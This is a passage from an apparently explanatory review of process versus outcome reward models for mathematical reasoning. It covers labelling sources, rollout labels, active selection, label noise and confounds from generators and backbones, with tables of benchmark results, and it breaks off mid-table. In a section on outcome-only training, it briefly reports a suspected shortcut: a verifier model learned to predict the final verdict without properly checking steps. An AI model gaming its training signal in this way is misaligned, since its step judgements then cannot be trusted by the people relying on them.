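A fourth series in the same experiment tested active selection, which means choosing to label the solutions that a model is likely to score incorrectly. The team trained a small "selector" PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. Of the solutions chosen for training, 80% were the wrong ones that the selector scored highest, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. The large PRM then labelled them all.

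This should help because best-of-N picks a wrong answer if the reward model scores even one wrong solution above all the correct ones. If a type of wrong solution that the reward model scores highly appears once in every 500 samples, a random training set of 100 solutions per problem has an 18% chance of including it for a given problem. A selector searching 1,000 solutions has an 86% chance of finding it, and will then rank it near the top. At test time, with 1,860 samples, the chance that it appears is 98%.

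The large PRM's lead over the ORM widened as the number of samples rose, perhaps partly because the PRM had trained on the kind of solution that a larger search finds. Better labels could produce the same pattern, and the large-scale comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that active selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling, based on the slopes of two lines fitted with and without selection. This figure is best read as a rough average. Their plot has a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a constant 2.6-fold saving would appear as two parallel lines. If the slopes differ, the saving changes with the size of the dataset. The largest actively selected set also fell slightly below its trend line, probably because choosing 200 solutions from a pool of 1,000 is less selective than choosing fewer.

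The estimate also doesn't describe the procedure that built the large PRM's dataset, because that procedure retrained the PRM between rounds. When the team tried retraining the selector in the small experiment, training was unstable and the resulting models were no better. If the factor of 2.6 did apply to the large dataset, its 75,000 selected solutions would be equivalent to about 195,000 random ones, about a sixth of the 1.2 million the ORM was probably trained on.

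Active selection also mixes the two kinds of supervision, because the selector uses the answer key to identify wrong solutions. A PRM trained on actively selected solutions therefore relies on final-answer checks for a large pool of solutions and step labels for a small part of it. The budget for that PRM should include generating and checking the whole pool.

OpenAI did not report an equivalent series for ORMs. Its four curves cover PRMs with and without selection, but ORMs only without it. The closest it came was the mixture of PRM-selected and random solutions in the large experiment, where the selection was tuned to the PRM. A proper test would use an ORM's own scores to select hard examples for it, including correct solutions it had scored too low, which would guard against the tidy-solution problem.

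Later work by Duan and colleagues supports selection for PRMs. With half the labelling budget, their uncertainty-based method scored 3.3 percentage points higher than random selection on ProcessBench, which tests error-finding. They chose the highlighted settings from a grid scored on that same benchmark, which somewhat inflates the figure, though most of the other settings also beat random selection. Their method doesn't need an answer key, but they did not apply it to an ORM.

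*AceMath* (2024) selects training solutions for an ORM in almost the opposite way. The team collected answers from 14 language models and ranked them with an existing reward model. It then sampled from the highest-scoring correct solutions and the lowest-scoring wrong ones. The aim was to avoid correct answers that a checking program had marked wrong because of their format, such as 0.5 in place of ½. Average best-of-8 accuracy over seven test sets rose from 67.07% with random sampling to 67.41%. That 0.34-point gain comes from a test of cleaning labels, so it doesn't show how training on convincing mistakes would affect an ORM.

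The same paper suggests that other parts of an ORM baseline can also be untuned. For the larger AceMath model, replacing ordinary cross-entropy with a loss that compares correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem raised accuracy from 68.66% to 69.53%. OpenAI's ORM used single-solution labels and did not rebalance correct and incorrect samples. This doesn't show that a better-tuned ORM would have closed the 5.8-point gap, but the PRM used a selection procedure developed over ten rounds, while the ORM used a standard recipe.

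### Whether scale explains DeepMind's tie

Lightman and colleagues list three main differences between their study and the one by Uesato and colleagues: they used a more capable model, harder problems and many more step labels. Based on the curves from their small-scale experiment, they conclude that the additional step labels explain the studies' different results.

Step labels helped even with small reward models, which is good evidence against model size as the reason they beat final-answer labels on MATH but only tied with them on GSM8K. The difficulty of the problems is harder to rule out. The OpenAI team varied the amount of data on MATH but never ran the comparison on GSM8K, so we can't tell from its results whether more step labels would have broken the tie there.

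DeepMind's study is also hard to place on those curves, which begin at one solution per problem. If the small experiment used the same 12,000 training problems as the large one, its smallest dataset had about 12,000 solutions, nearly eight times DeepMind's 1,560 step-labelled ones. Extending the PRM's curve down to 1,560 solutions would lower its accuracy further, while DeepMind's 96 final-answer labels per problem would fall well towards the right of the ORM's curve. Taken literally, the trend suggests that DeepMind's PRM should have performed worse than its ORM.

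It probably performed competitively because of the training it inherited from the ORM. *Athena* recommends improving PRMs the same way, with large-scale final-answer training as a kind of "pre-training" and a small number of high-quality step labels for "fine-tuning".

The number of problems matters as well. DeepMind's step labels covered 530 problems, about a thirteenth as many as its final-answer labels covered, while OpenAI's large PRM was trained on about 12,000. Given what Hou and colleagues found about the value of extra questions, some of the apparent effect of more step labels may come from labelling more problems. A team could separate the two effects by labelling two sets with the same number of solutions, one drawn from 530 problems and the other from several thousand.

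A small training set doesn't always remove the advantage of step labels. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which labels steps automatically by rollouts, the PRM was about 4 points more accurate than the ORM when each had 10,000 training instances. This fits OpenAI's finding that step labels give better results at every training-set size when both models train on the same solutions. If scale explains the tie in DeepMind's study, it does so because the ORM had hundreds of times more data than the step-label stage, rather than because the step-labelled set was small in absolute terms.

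DeepMind's result is therefore poor evidence that step labels are useless, but nobody has shown that the two studies would have agreed if they had used equal amounts of data.

### Step labels for only part of the training data

A PRM can also have step labels for some subjects and only final labels for others. Hou and colleagues trained general-purpose reward models on a mixture of roughly 40% open conversation, 30% mathematics and 30% code. Their ORM had one label per solution in mathematics and code, and human preferences for conversation. Their PRM had the same kinds of supervision plus rollout labels for the steps of mathematics solutions. In code and conversation, therefore, the PRM learned from outcomes, as the ORM did.

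The team trained both kinds at two sizes, 9 billion and 32 billion parameters, and compared them by best-of-64. On MATH-500, the 500 test problems from OpenAI's study, the PRM was ahead at both sizes. The other two tests gave no consistent winner:

| Test | Step labels for this subject in training? | 9-billion model | 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | yes | PRM ahead | PRM ahead |
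| LiveCodeBench (programming) | no | PRM ahead | ORM ahead |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | no | ORM ahead | PRM ahead |

Hou and colleagues conclude that PRMs struggle to generalise beyond the tasks for which they have step labels. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that step labels in mathematics brought no dependable benefit elsewhere. If a model had learned something harmful from those labels, it should do worse at both sizes. Instead, which model does better changes with size, and it changes in opposite directions on the two tests. Chance differences between training runs could produce that pattern.

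The programming and science tests also measure different things. Code made up nearly a third of the training data but had only final labels, so LiveCodeBench shows whether step labels in one subject help or hurt performance in another. Graduate-level science was not among the listed training subjects, so GPQA tests how well both models transfer to unfamiliar material. Neither PRM had step labels for code or science, so neither test compares step-level with final-answer supervision within its own subject.

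Averaging the three tests would give a small or uncertain PRM advantage, but this would not show that step labels hardly matter. The average would depend mainly on how many of the tests were in mathematics. The same caution applies to public PRMs tested in other fields. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a PRM for several subjects, notes that the open-source PRMs it evaluated were all trained on solutions to MATH and GSM8K problems. A poor score for one of them in law or biology reflects gaps in its training data as well as the kind of label it used.

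Hou and colleagues recommend creating step labels for every task a developer cares about, but they had not found an effective way to do so outside mathematics. They used only outcome reward models (ORMs) in their own reinforcement learning experiments.

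## Labels from people, stronger models and rollouts

Step labels for mathematics come mainly from people, stronger language models or rollouts, while final-answer labels usually come from an answer key. An experiment that compares a PRM with an ORM therefore often changes the source of the labels as well as their level of detail. Each source of step labels gives the PRM something the ORM lacks.

| Source of step labels | What the PRM gets that an answer key does not provide |
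|---|---|
| People | Human judgements of the reasoning |
| A stronger model | Some of that model's mathematical ability |
| Rollouts | Many more checked answers, and some of the ability of the model that writes the continuations |

The source of step labels is easy to confuse. For example, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes *Math-Shepherd* as validating steps with symbolic tools, but *Math-Shepherd*'s labels come from rollouts.

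### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model labels steps for an 8-billion-parameter PRM, while an 8-billion-parameter ORM learns from an answer key. If the PRM does better, it may be because step labels locate mistakes. It may also be because distillation taught the PRM to detect errors it would never have learned to detect from final answers alone.

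Lee and colleagues used a design like this in their 14-domain experiment. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the steps of solutions written by the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the ORM's labels came from the answer key. The PRM only tied with the ORM, even though its labels came from a stronger model. The tie is hard to interpret because errors in those labels could have cancelled out a real benefit from step-level detail.

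The source of the labels can matter a lot even when every model is trained on step labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the same 860,000 solutions once by rollouts and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, then trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each version. ProcessBench scores models by F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. The PRM trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5 and the one trained on rollout labels scored 40.1, but the rollout-trained PRM did better at picking answers. The judge itself scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, so the PRM trained on its labels had learned only part of its ability.

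To separate distillation from step-level detail, a team can ask the same teacher for one verdict per solution and train the ORM on those verdicts. Both arms then learn from the stronger model. OpenAI's small-scale experiment included this control, and step labels still came out ahead. Access to a better teacher can't explain that remaining advantage, but two other differences might:

- **Amount of teaching.** The PRM gets several labels per solution, so it may benefit simply from seeing more of the teacher's judgements. Giving the ORM verdicts on additional solutions would help to test this.
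- **Accuracy of the labels.** A teacher can be good at judging steps and poor at judging whole solutions. If it wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps, independently of each other, and rejects any solution with a rejected step, it will reject 26% of flawless ten-step solutions. The ORM would then learn from much noisier labels than the PRM.

Lee and colleagues came closer to a same-teacher comparison with their generative reward models, which write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, wrote the example checks for both the ORM and the PRM, and the team discarded any check that disagreed with the known labels. A step-by-step check has more chances to disagree, so the ORM's training set kept 171,780 examples and the PRM's only 94,156. The discarded checks came disproportionately from long solutions, and Lee and colleagues partly attribute the generative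 PRM's poor results to this loss.

### How rollout labels work

Rollout labels need no judge. *Math-Shepherd* defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer, and labels each step as follows:

1. Take a written solution and cut it off after step i.
2. Have a second model, the completer, write N continuations from that point, each ending in a final answer.
3. Compare each of those answers, a₁ to a_N, with the correct answer a*.
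4. Convert the results into a hard or a soft label.

The hard label is

yᵢ = 1 if at least one aⱼ = a*, and 0 otherwise.

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed:

yᵢ = (number of aⱼ equal to a*) / N.

Take the apple problem from earlier, where the right answer is $18 and the model wrote 12 × 4 = 46 in its fourth step. With eight continuations per step, the results might look like this:

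| Step | Continuations reaching $18 | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 120 apples | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | correct |
| 2. 108 good apples | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | correct |
| 3. 12 bags | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| 4. 12 × 4 = 46 dollars | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | incorrect |
| 5. 16 dollars | none; the answer is already wrong | 0 | 0 | incorrect |

One continuation from step 4 redid the multiplication and reached the correct answer. Under hard labeling, one such success is enough to label the faulty step correct, so the first error appears to be in step 5.

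If each continuation succeeds with probability q, the chance of a positive hard label is 1 − (1 − q)⁸. A faulty step from which the completer recovers 10% of the time therefore gets a positive label 57% of the time. A correct step in a problem so hard that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time is wrongly labelled negative 43% of the time. Hard labels thus accept too many faulty steps when the completer is good at recovering from mistakes, and reject too many correct steps when it rarely solves the problem. Soft labels have no such cut-off, but eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

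The *Math-Shepherd* team checked its method against 160 GSM8K steps that it had labelled by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, hard labels were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which the team attributes to false positives. Each extra continuation gives a faulty step another chance to reach the correct answer by luck.

Neither *Math-Shepherd* nor Zhang and colleagues found much difference between PRMs trained on unfiltered hard and soft labels. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which rollouts and a judge model agreed about the location of the error, hard labels did clearly better. They also tried requiring more successful continuations before counting a step as correct, but this made the PRMs worse, possibly because rejecting good steps does more damage than accepting some bad ones.

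Zhang and colleagues point out that training on rollout labels produces a value model, which predicts future success, while a PRM is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct. Every rollout label is computed from final answers, so comparing a PRM trained on these labels with an ORM tests whether it helps to spread outcome information over the steps. The comparison can't show whether human judgements of steps would help.

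The quality of rollout labels also depends on the completer. In *Math-Shepherd*'s tests, larger completers produced better labels, and a completer that had not been trained on the questions being labelled produced much worse ones. Some of what a PRM learns from rollouts may therefore come from the completer's training data.

### Math-Shepherd's comparison

*Math-Shepherd* provides one of the better-matched comparisons between a PRM and an ORM. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each wrote 15 solutions per training problem. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. A 7-billion-parameter completer wrote eight continuations from each step, and the PRM trained on the hard labels derived from them.

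Both kinds of reward model used the same solutions and the same backbone (LLaMA2-70B for GSM8K and LLemma-34B for MATH) and trained for one epoch. Each then picked from 256 solutions per test problem. The table gives accuracy averaged over three sets of samples.

| Generator | Test | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | PRM lead over ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 1.4 |
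| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 0.7 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH-500 | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 4.1 |
| LLemma-34B | MATH-500 | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH-500 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 1.7 |

The PRM leads in every row, though no single lead is conclusive. The earlier rule of thumb requires a lead of about 1.5 points on GSM8K at this accuracy and 4.4 on MATH-500. That rule may be too strict for reward models that choose from the same solutions. But the six rows aren't independent, since they involve only two pairs of reward models and two sets of questions.

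The PRM also provided better rewards for reinforcement learning than the ORM did. With Mistral-7B as the generator, scores were 2.3 points higher on GSM8K and 1.7 points higher on MATH.

Distillation from a stronger model probably doesn't explain these results, because the completer was much smaller than the reward models. But labelling took more compute for the PRM than for the other arm, because the PRM's labels drew on many extra checked answers. The experiment therefore shows only that rollouts can improve a reward model when the set of solutions is fixed.

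*Math-Shepherd* also reports that a PRM trained on its automatic labels beat one trained on OpenAI's human labels on MATH. The paper says this is probably because people had labelled GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those the PRM had to rank, and because its own dataset is four times as large. The result is therefore little evidence about whether rollouts label better than people.

### Step scores from final answers alone

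A model can learn to score steps without any step labels. Yuan and colleagues' implicit PRM was an early example, and newer methods find errors much more accurately.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the idea that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. Their model predicts a probability pₜ that the solution contains an error by step t. It then combines these into one prediction for the whole solution,

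p̂ = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

Training compares p̂ with the final-answer label. Steps that look wrong get more weight, and the constant α controls how much more. In the apple problem, a good model might output 0.1 for the first three steps and 0.9 for the last two. The combined prediction would be 0.58 with α = 1 and 0.88 with α = 0.2.

Taking the highest pₜ, though seemingly more natural, failed because the model learned to output almost zero until the last step and then score the whole solution there, as an ORM would. The weighted sum avoids this by giving every step some influence on the prediction.

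Jia and colleagues trained this model on *Math-Shepherd*'s solutions, using only final-answer correctness and not the rollout labels. It scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for a PRM trained on the rollout labels with the same 7-billion-parameter backbone. They chose α using ProcessBench's MATH problems, which gave their model an advantage, but the gap is still about 11 points on the other three parts of ProcessBench. In best-of-N on MATH-500, their model averaged 55.2% and the rollout-trained PRM 53.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

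*Math-Shepherd*'s PRM beat a conventional ORM, but these results show that a better way of learning from the ORM's labels does at least as well as the PRM. The PRM's advantage may have come from training the model to predict at every step, and rollout labels may be only one way to do that.

The same method allows a cleaner test of label detail, because both models' labels can come from the same source. Jia and colleagues took 30,000 solutions from OpenAI's human-labelled dataset. They trained one model on the step labels and another, with the same backbone, only on whether a person had found an error anywhere in the solution. The second came close to the first on ProcessBench at the best value of α. In a similar test on a dataset covering 14 subjects, the model with step labels scored 49.5 and the one with solution labels 46.0. Knowing where the errors were therefore added about 3.5 points,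 even though the task itself was to find errors. However, the team needed step labels to choose α, so the second model still depended partly on them.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a generative model to reason about a solution, label each step and then give an overall verdict. The model earns a reward only if the verdict matches the final-answer label. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. The step labels improved even though the reward did not depend on them, because checking the steps helps the model reach the right verdict.

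Much of this ability was probably in the backbone already. Training raised a related model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it gave labels without reasoning first. In best-of-8, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 72.8% before training and 73.3% after. A PRM of the same size trained on cleaned-up rollout labels reached 69.2%, but it gave its scores without writing any reasoning. That gap shouldn't be credited to final-answer labels, since the reasoning model was ahead even before training.

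The method can also fail. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the backbone, verdicts kept improving, but step labels peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model learned to predict the verdict without checking the steps properly.

A model that outputs step scores may have learned entirely from final answers. If a paper classifies models as "PRMs" or "ORMs" by what they output, it can end up comparing models that were both trained with final-answer supervision.

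### Errors in the labels

Most errors in answer-key labels are false positives, which train an ORM to score bad reasoning highly. In ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues count 7 false positives among roughly 400 solutions to GSM8K problems, 94 among 1,000 for MATH and 259 among 1,000 for Omni-MATH, a much harder collection. These aren't natural rates, because benchmark designers choose which solutions to include, but the trend suggests that answer-key labels are less reliable on harder problems, where step labels carry the most information.

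Rollout labels don't solve this. A continuation with faulty reasoning still counts as a success if its final answer is right.

Jia and colleagues measured the effect of false positives on their own method by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions in their human-labelled training set with flawed solutions labelled as correct. The ProcessBench score fell from 64.3 to 62.0, with most of the loss already present when 5% were replaced. The effect is modest, but the model was designed to find errors, and a conventional ORM choosing among answers might react differently.

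For PRMs, the main evidence comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who randomly flipped some of the step labels in OpenAI's human-labelled dataset. They varied both the share of solutions affected and the chance that each step label in those solutions would flip. They then tested how well the trained models, with backbones of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, could tell right from wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. Discriminative PRMs, the usual kind that output a score directly, were highly sensitive to the flipped labels, while generative PRMs were less sensitive.

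Part of the reason may be that one wrong step label can make much of a solution less useful for training. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, only 35% of flawless ten-step solutions keep all their labels correct. Lee and colleagues also train their PRMs only up to the first step labelled incorrect. If they applied that rule after flipping the labels, the PRM would train on an average of 6.5 steps of a flawless ten-step solution, and one of those would often be mislabelled.

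Lee and colleagues recommend ORMs when labels are very noisy. Their experiment shows that PRMs deteriorate badly under noise, but not that ORMs do better, because they flipped step labels and plotted results only for PRMs. An ORM trained on randomly flipped final-answer labels might also have deteriorated badly. The advice is still reasonable when a reliable answer key is available, since final-answer labels will then contain few errors other than false positives. It is much weaker when a person or a model has to judge the whole solution.

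Random flips are also a poor imitation of the errors in real step labels. A rollout method makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, such as rejecting good steps in hard problems, and a PRM can learn the pattern. More data helps average out random errors but won't correct a consistent bias.

Filtering can remove some of these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which rollouts and the 72-billion-parameter judge agreed, about 40% of their 860,000. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. But this filtering adds a stronger teacher and probably removes many of the ambiguous solutions. If a comparison filters only the PRM's data, it should at least train the ORM on the same filtered solutions.

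## Different generators and backbones

Any test of a reward model depends on three language models: the generator that writes the training solutions, the generator whose solutions the reward model ranks at test time, and the reward model's own backbone. Changing any of the three can affect accuracy more than changing the kind of label.

Researchers who download finished reward models often change several of these at once. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, give the origins of the PRMs they tested, two of which come from the open-source project RLHFlow:

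| PRM | Backbone | Models that wrote the training solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeekMath-7B |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Llama-2 and Qwen2-Math models |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models |

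The two RLHFlow models share a backbone and differ mainly in which generator produced their training solutions. Models from different developers also differ in their labels and training recipes.

### How much the generator mattered at DeepMind

Uesato and colleagues made several generators from one 70-billion-parameter base model. The simplest was the base model prompted with five worked examples. They trained a second from the prompted model using reinforcement learning on final answers, and a third by fine-tuning on the worked solutions to GSM8K's training problems. The table gives final-answer error for three ways of choosing among 96 samples.

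| Generator | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | 41.5% | 27.8% | not tested |
| Prompted, then trained on final answers | 23.5% | 16.6% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 22.3% | 14.8% | 14.1% |

With an ORM in both cases, replacing the prompted generator with the fine-tuned one cut the error by 13 points. Replacing the ORM with a PRM cut it by another 0.7 points. A comparison that gave the PRM even a slightly better generator could therefore produce a much larger gap than DeepMind measured between the reward models.

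The 13-point difference combines the effects of the generator, the ORM's training data and the ORM's initial weights. Each ORM was trained on its own generator's solutions, and the ORM for the fine-tuned generator started from that generator's weights, while the other started from the base model. Majority voting gives a cleaner measure of the generator's effect because it needs no reward model. Under majority voting, the fine-tuned generator's advantage is larger, at 19.2 points.

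The fine-tuned generator also makes the "ORM" result harder to interpret. It learned to imitate complete human solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as process-based supervision, although nobody marked those steps as right or wrong. The ORM inherited this training through its starting weights. The 14.8% figure therefore comes from a system trained with final-answer labels in one part and step-by-step human text in the other. Uesato and colleagues treat it as the process-based result when comparing it with 16.6% and as the outcome-based result when comparing it with 14.1%.

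The 16.6% figure better represents a system supervised almost entirely by final answers, because its generator saw five worked examples and otherwise learned only from whether its answers were right. The gap between that system and the one with a fine-tuned generator and a PRM is 2.5 points, of which 1.8 come from the generator and 0.7 from the reward model. By the earlier rule of thumb, the total gap is just large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but neither part is large enough on its own.

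Even that gap depends on how the generator learned from final answers. When the team trained the prompted generator to produce solutions that an ORM scored highly, and then reranked with an ORM, the error fell to 13.8%, slightly below the 14.1% with step labels. The paper describes picking the best of five training rounds by test error, which would make the reinforcement learning results look slightly better than they are.

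The generator also affects trace error more than the choice of reward model does. With ORM reranking, trace error was 12.4% for the generator trained on final answers and 4.4% for the fine-tuned generator. Switching the fine-tuned generator to PRM reranking lowered its trace error only to 3.5%. These figures are rough. The 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to find a mistake.

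DeepMind collected step labels only for the fine-tuned generator's solutions, so two cells in the PRM column are empty. A PRM might have helped the prompted generator much more, since that generator made many more errors. The 0.7-point difference applies to a generator that had already learned from thousands of worked solutions.

### Ranking another generator's solutions

A reward model learns to recognise the mistakes in its training solutions, but another generator may make different ones. Suppose a reward model detects 90% of arithmetic slips but only 30% of misread questions. If 80% of one generator's wrong solutions contain arithmetic slips and the rest misread the question, the reward model detects 78% of them. If another generator has the opposite mix, it detects 42%. Researchers call this distribution mismatch, and call the unfamiliar solutions out of distribution.

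Rollout labels can add a second kind of mismatch. Zhang and colleagues warn that training on estimates of future success may limit how well a PRM generalises. From the same correct step in a hard problem, a weak completer might reach the answer 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, giving soft labels of 0.1 and 0.9. A PRM trained on the weak completer's labels could then give low scores to good steps from a strong generator. This problem affects the ORM's final score less, because the solution is already complete and there is no continuation to predict.

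RLHFlow has published one of the few sets of results that vary both the training generator and the test generator. It trained ORMs and PRMs on solutions from a Mistral model and a DeepSeek model, each with 7 billion parameters. According to *Llama3.1 8B ORM Mistral Data*, RLHFlow's description of one of the ORMs, that ORM had the same backbone (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), batch size and learning rate as the PRMs. Each reward model chose among 1,024 solutions per problem.

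| Solutions to rank | Training solutions | GSM8K: majority voting | ORM | PRM | MATH: majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 84.2% | 90.1% | 92.4% | 36.8% | 43.6% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 89.7% | 93.4% | 93.0% | 57.4% | 52.4% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek | Mistral | 89.7% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.9% |

In the last two rows, the reward models have the same backbone and rank the same generator's solutions. On GSM8K, the PRM leads by 1.6 points if the reward models were trained on Mistral's solutions and trails by 0.4 if they were trained on DeepSeek's. Either gap could be chance, but a paper with only one of these rows would have reported a different winner depending on which row it included. On MATH, the PRM leads by 2.0 points in one case and 5.7 in the other.

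The PRM's 5.7-point lead over the ORM is weaker evidence for step labels than it looks, because the PRM beat majority voting by only 0.7 points. The rest of the lead comes from the ORM, which scored 5 points below majority voting on solutions from the same generator it had trained on. Generator mismatch can't explain this, since the ORM trained on Mistral's solutions did better, at 54.9%. The DeepSeek training set may have been bad for the ORM in some other way, such as its balance of right and wrong solutions.

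Matching the generators raised the PRM's score by a little over a point on both GSM8K and MATH. It raised the ORM's score by 3.1 points on GSM8K but lowered it by 2.5 on MATH. A fourth row, with reward models trained on DeepSeek's solutions ranking Mistral's, would help show whether the DeepSeek training set was the problem.

Yuan and colleagues tested the two RLHFlow PRMs on 500 MATH problems with other generators. In best-of-64 on solutions from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the PRM trained on Mistral data scored 30.2% and the one trained on DeepSeek data scored 25.2%. On solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Mistral-trained PRM scored 50.6% and the DeepSeek-trained PRM scored 55.8%. Both averaged 49.1% over three generators and three sample sizes, so the average doesn't show these two gaps of about five points in opposite directions. Each gap is hard to attribute to chance.

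The same tests contain a reversal between an ORM and a PRM. The released Math-Shepherd PRM and SkyworkRM-Llama3.1-8B, which Yuan and colleagues class as an ORM, compare as follows in best-of-64:

| Generator at test time | SkyworkRM (ORM) | Math-Shepherd (PRM) | PRM lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.4% | 20.4% | −3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.2% | 52.8% | +4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0% | 65.6% | −6.4 |

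The table is a good reason to distrust any comparison of downloaded reward models that uses a single generator. It is not evidence about step labels, because these two models differ in backbone, problems and training solutions.

### Length and room for improvement

A PRM can learn to favor solutions of a certain length from the generator that produced its training data. Liu and colleagues found that solutions in the training data for the two RLHFlow PRMs averaged 237 tokens in the Mistral set and 333 in the DeepSeek set, which also had longer steps. They then used each PRM to guide a search by selecting among candidate steps during generation. With the same generator and search budget, the PRM trained on DeepSeek data led to nearly twice as many generated tokens as the one trained on Mistral data.

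In one example, the problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, guided by the PRM trained on Mistral data, used 890 tokens and answered 660, which contains a 6. The PRM gave the incorrect step a score of 0.87. When guided by the other PRM, the generator tried one candidate after another for 2,419 tokens and found the right answer, 2220. A single example proves little, but this one shows how a preference learned from one generator can steer another towards a short wrong answer.

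In the same study, search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while search with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs kept improving as the budget grew. Liu and colleagues blame poor generalisation across generators, but say the backbone may also be responsible. The stronger PRMs all had Qwen2.5-Math backbones, so these results can't separate the two explanations.

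The test generator also limits how much any reward model can add. Liu and colleagues combined PRMs with a search strategy chosen to suit each generator and problem difficulty, and compared the results with majority voting on MATH-500:

| Generator | Majority voting | With PRM and search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 39.0% | 66.2% | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.4% | 80.6% | 14.2 |
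| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 91.0% | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 87.2% | 91.8% | 4.6 |

Suppose step labels let a reward model remove an extra tenth of the errors that remain after majority voting. This would raise accuracy by 6.1 points with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, enough to show up on 500 problems, but by only 1.3 points with the largest Qwen model, which would probably look like a tie. A null result with a strong generator and an easy test set is therefore weak evidence that the kind of label makes no difference.

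### The same data on another backbone

*FreePRM* (2025) lists ProcessBench F1 scores for two PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd data. The released PRM has a Mistral-7B backbone, and the other uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| ProcessBench part | Mistral backbone | Qwen2.5-Math backbone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.9 | 62.5 | +14.6 |
| MATH | 29.5 | 31.6 | +2.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.8 | 13.7 | −11.1 |
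| Omni-MATH | 23.8 | 7.7 | −16.1 |
| Average | 31.5 | 28.9 | −2.6 |

A backbone with more mathematical training did much better on grade-school problems but much worse on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, the PRM with the Qwen backbone marked 95% of the flawless solutions as correct but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, so it accepted nearly every solution. The training settings may also have differed. Still, changes of 15 points in either direction, with the dataset unchanged, are several times larger than most published gaps between ORMs and PRMs.

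The name of a training method is not enough to identify a baseline. When Yuan and colleagues retrained a Math-Shepherd PRM on their own solutions with a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct backbone, it averaged 47.8%, compared with 45.6% for the released model. The retrained model scored 6.4 points higher on Mistral's solutions in best-of-64 and the same on those from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If a new method beats the released model by two points, the gain might come only from a newer backbone.

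Giving both arms the same backbone removes this confound, but the size of the effect can still depend on the backbone. A strong model may already be able to check a calculation and need only final-answer labels to learn to use that ability, while a weak one may need step labels to learn where mistakes occur. If so, the advantage of step labels should shrink as backbones improve.

### Four reward models under one protocol

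Lee and colleagues ran the broadest comparison with shared backbones. They trained discriminative and generative versions of both the ORM and the PRM. The generative ORM ends its check with one verdict on the solution. The generative PRM gives a verdict on each step up to the first mistake and then an overall verdict.

The team ran the experiment once in mathematics and once on MMLU-Pro, a collection of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 domains, including mathematics, law, history and physics.

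| | Mathematics | 14 domains |
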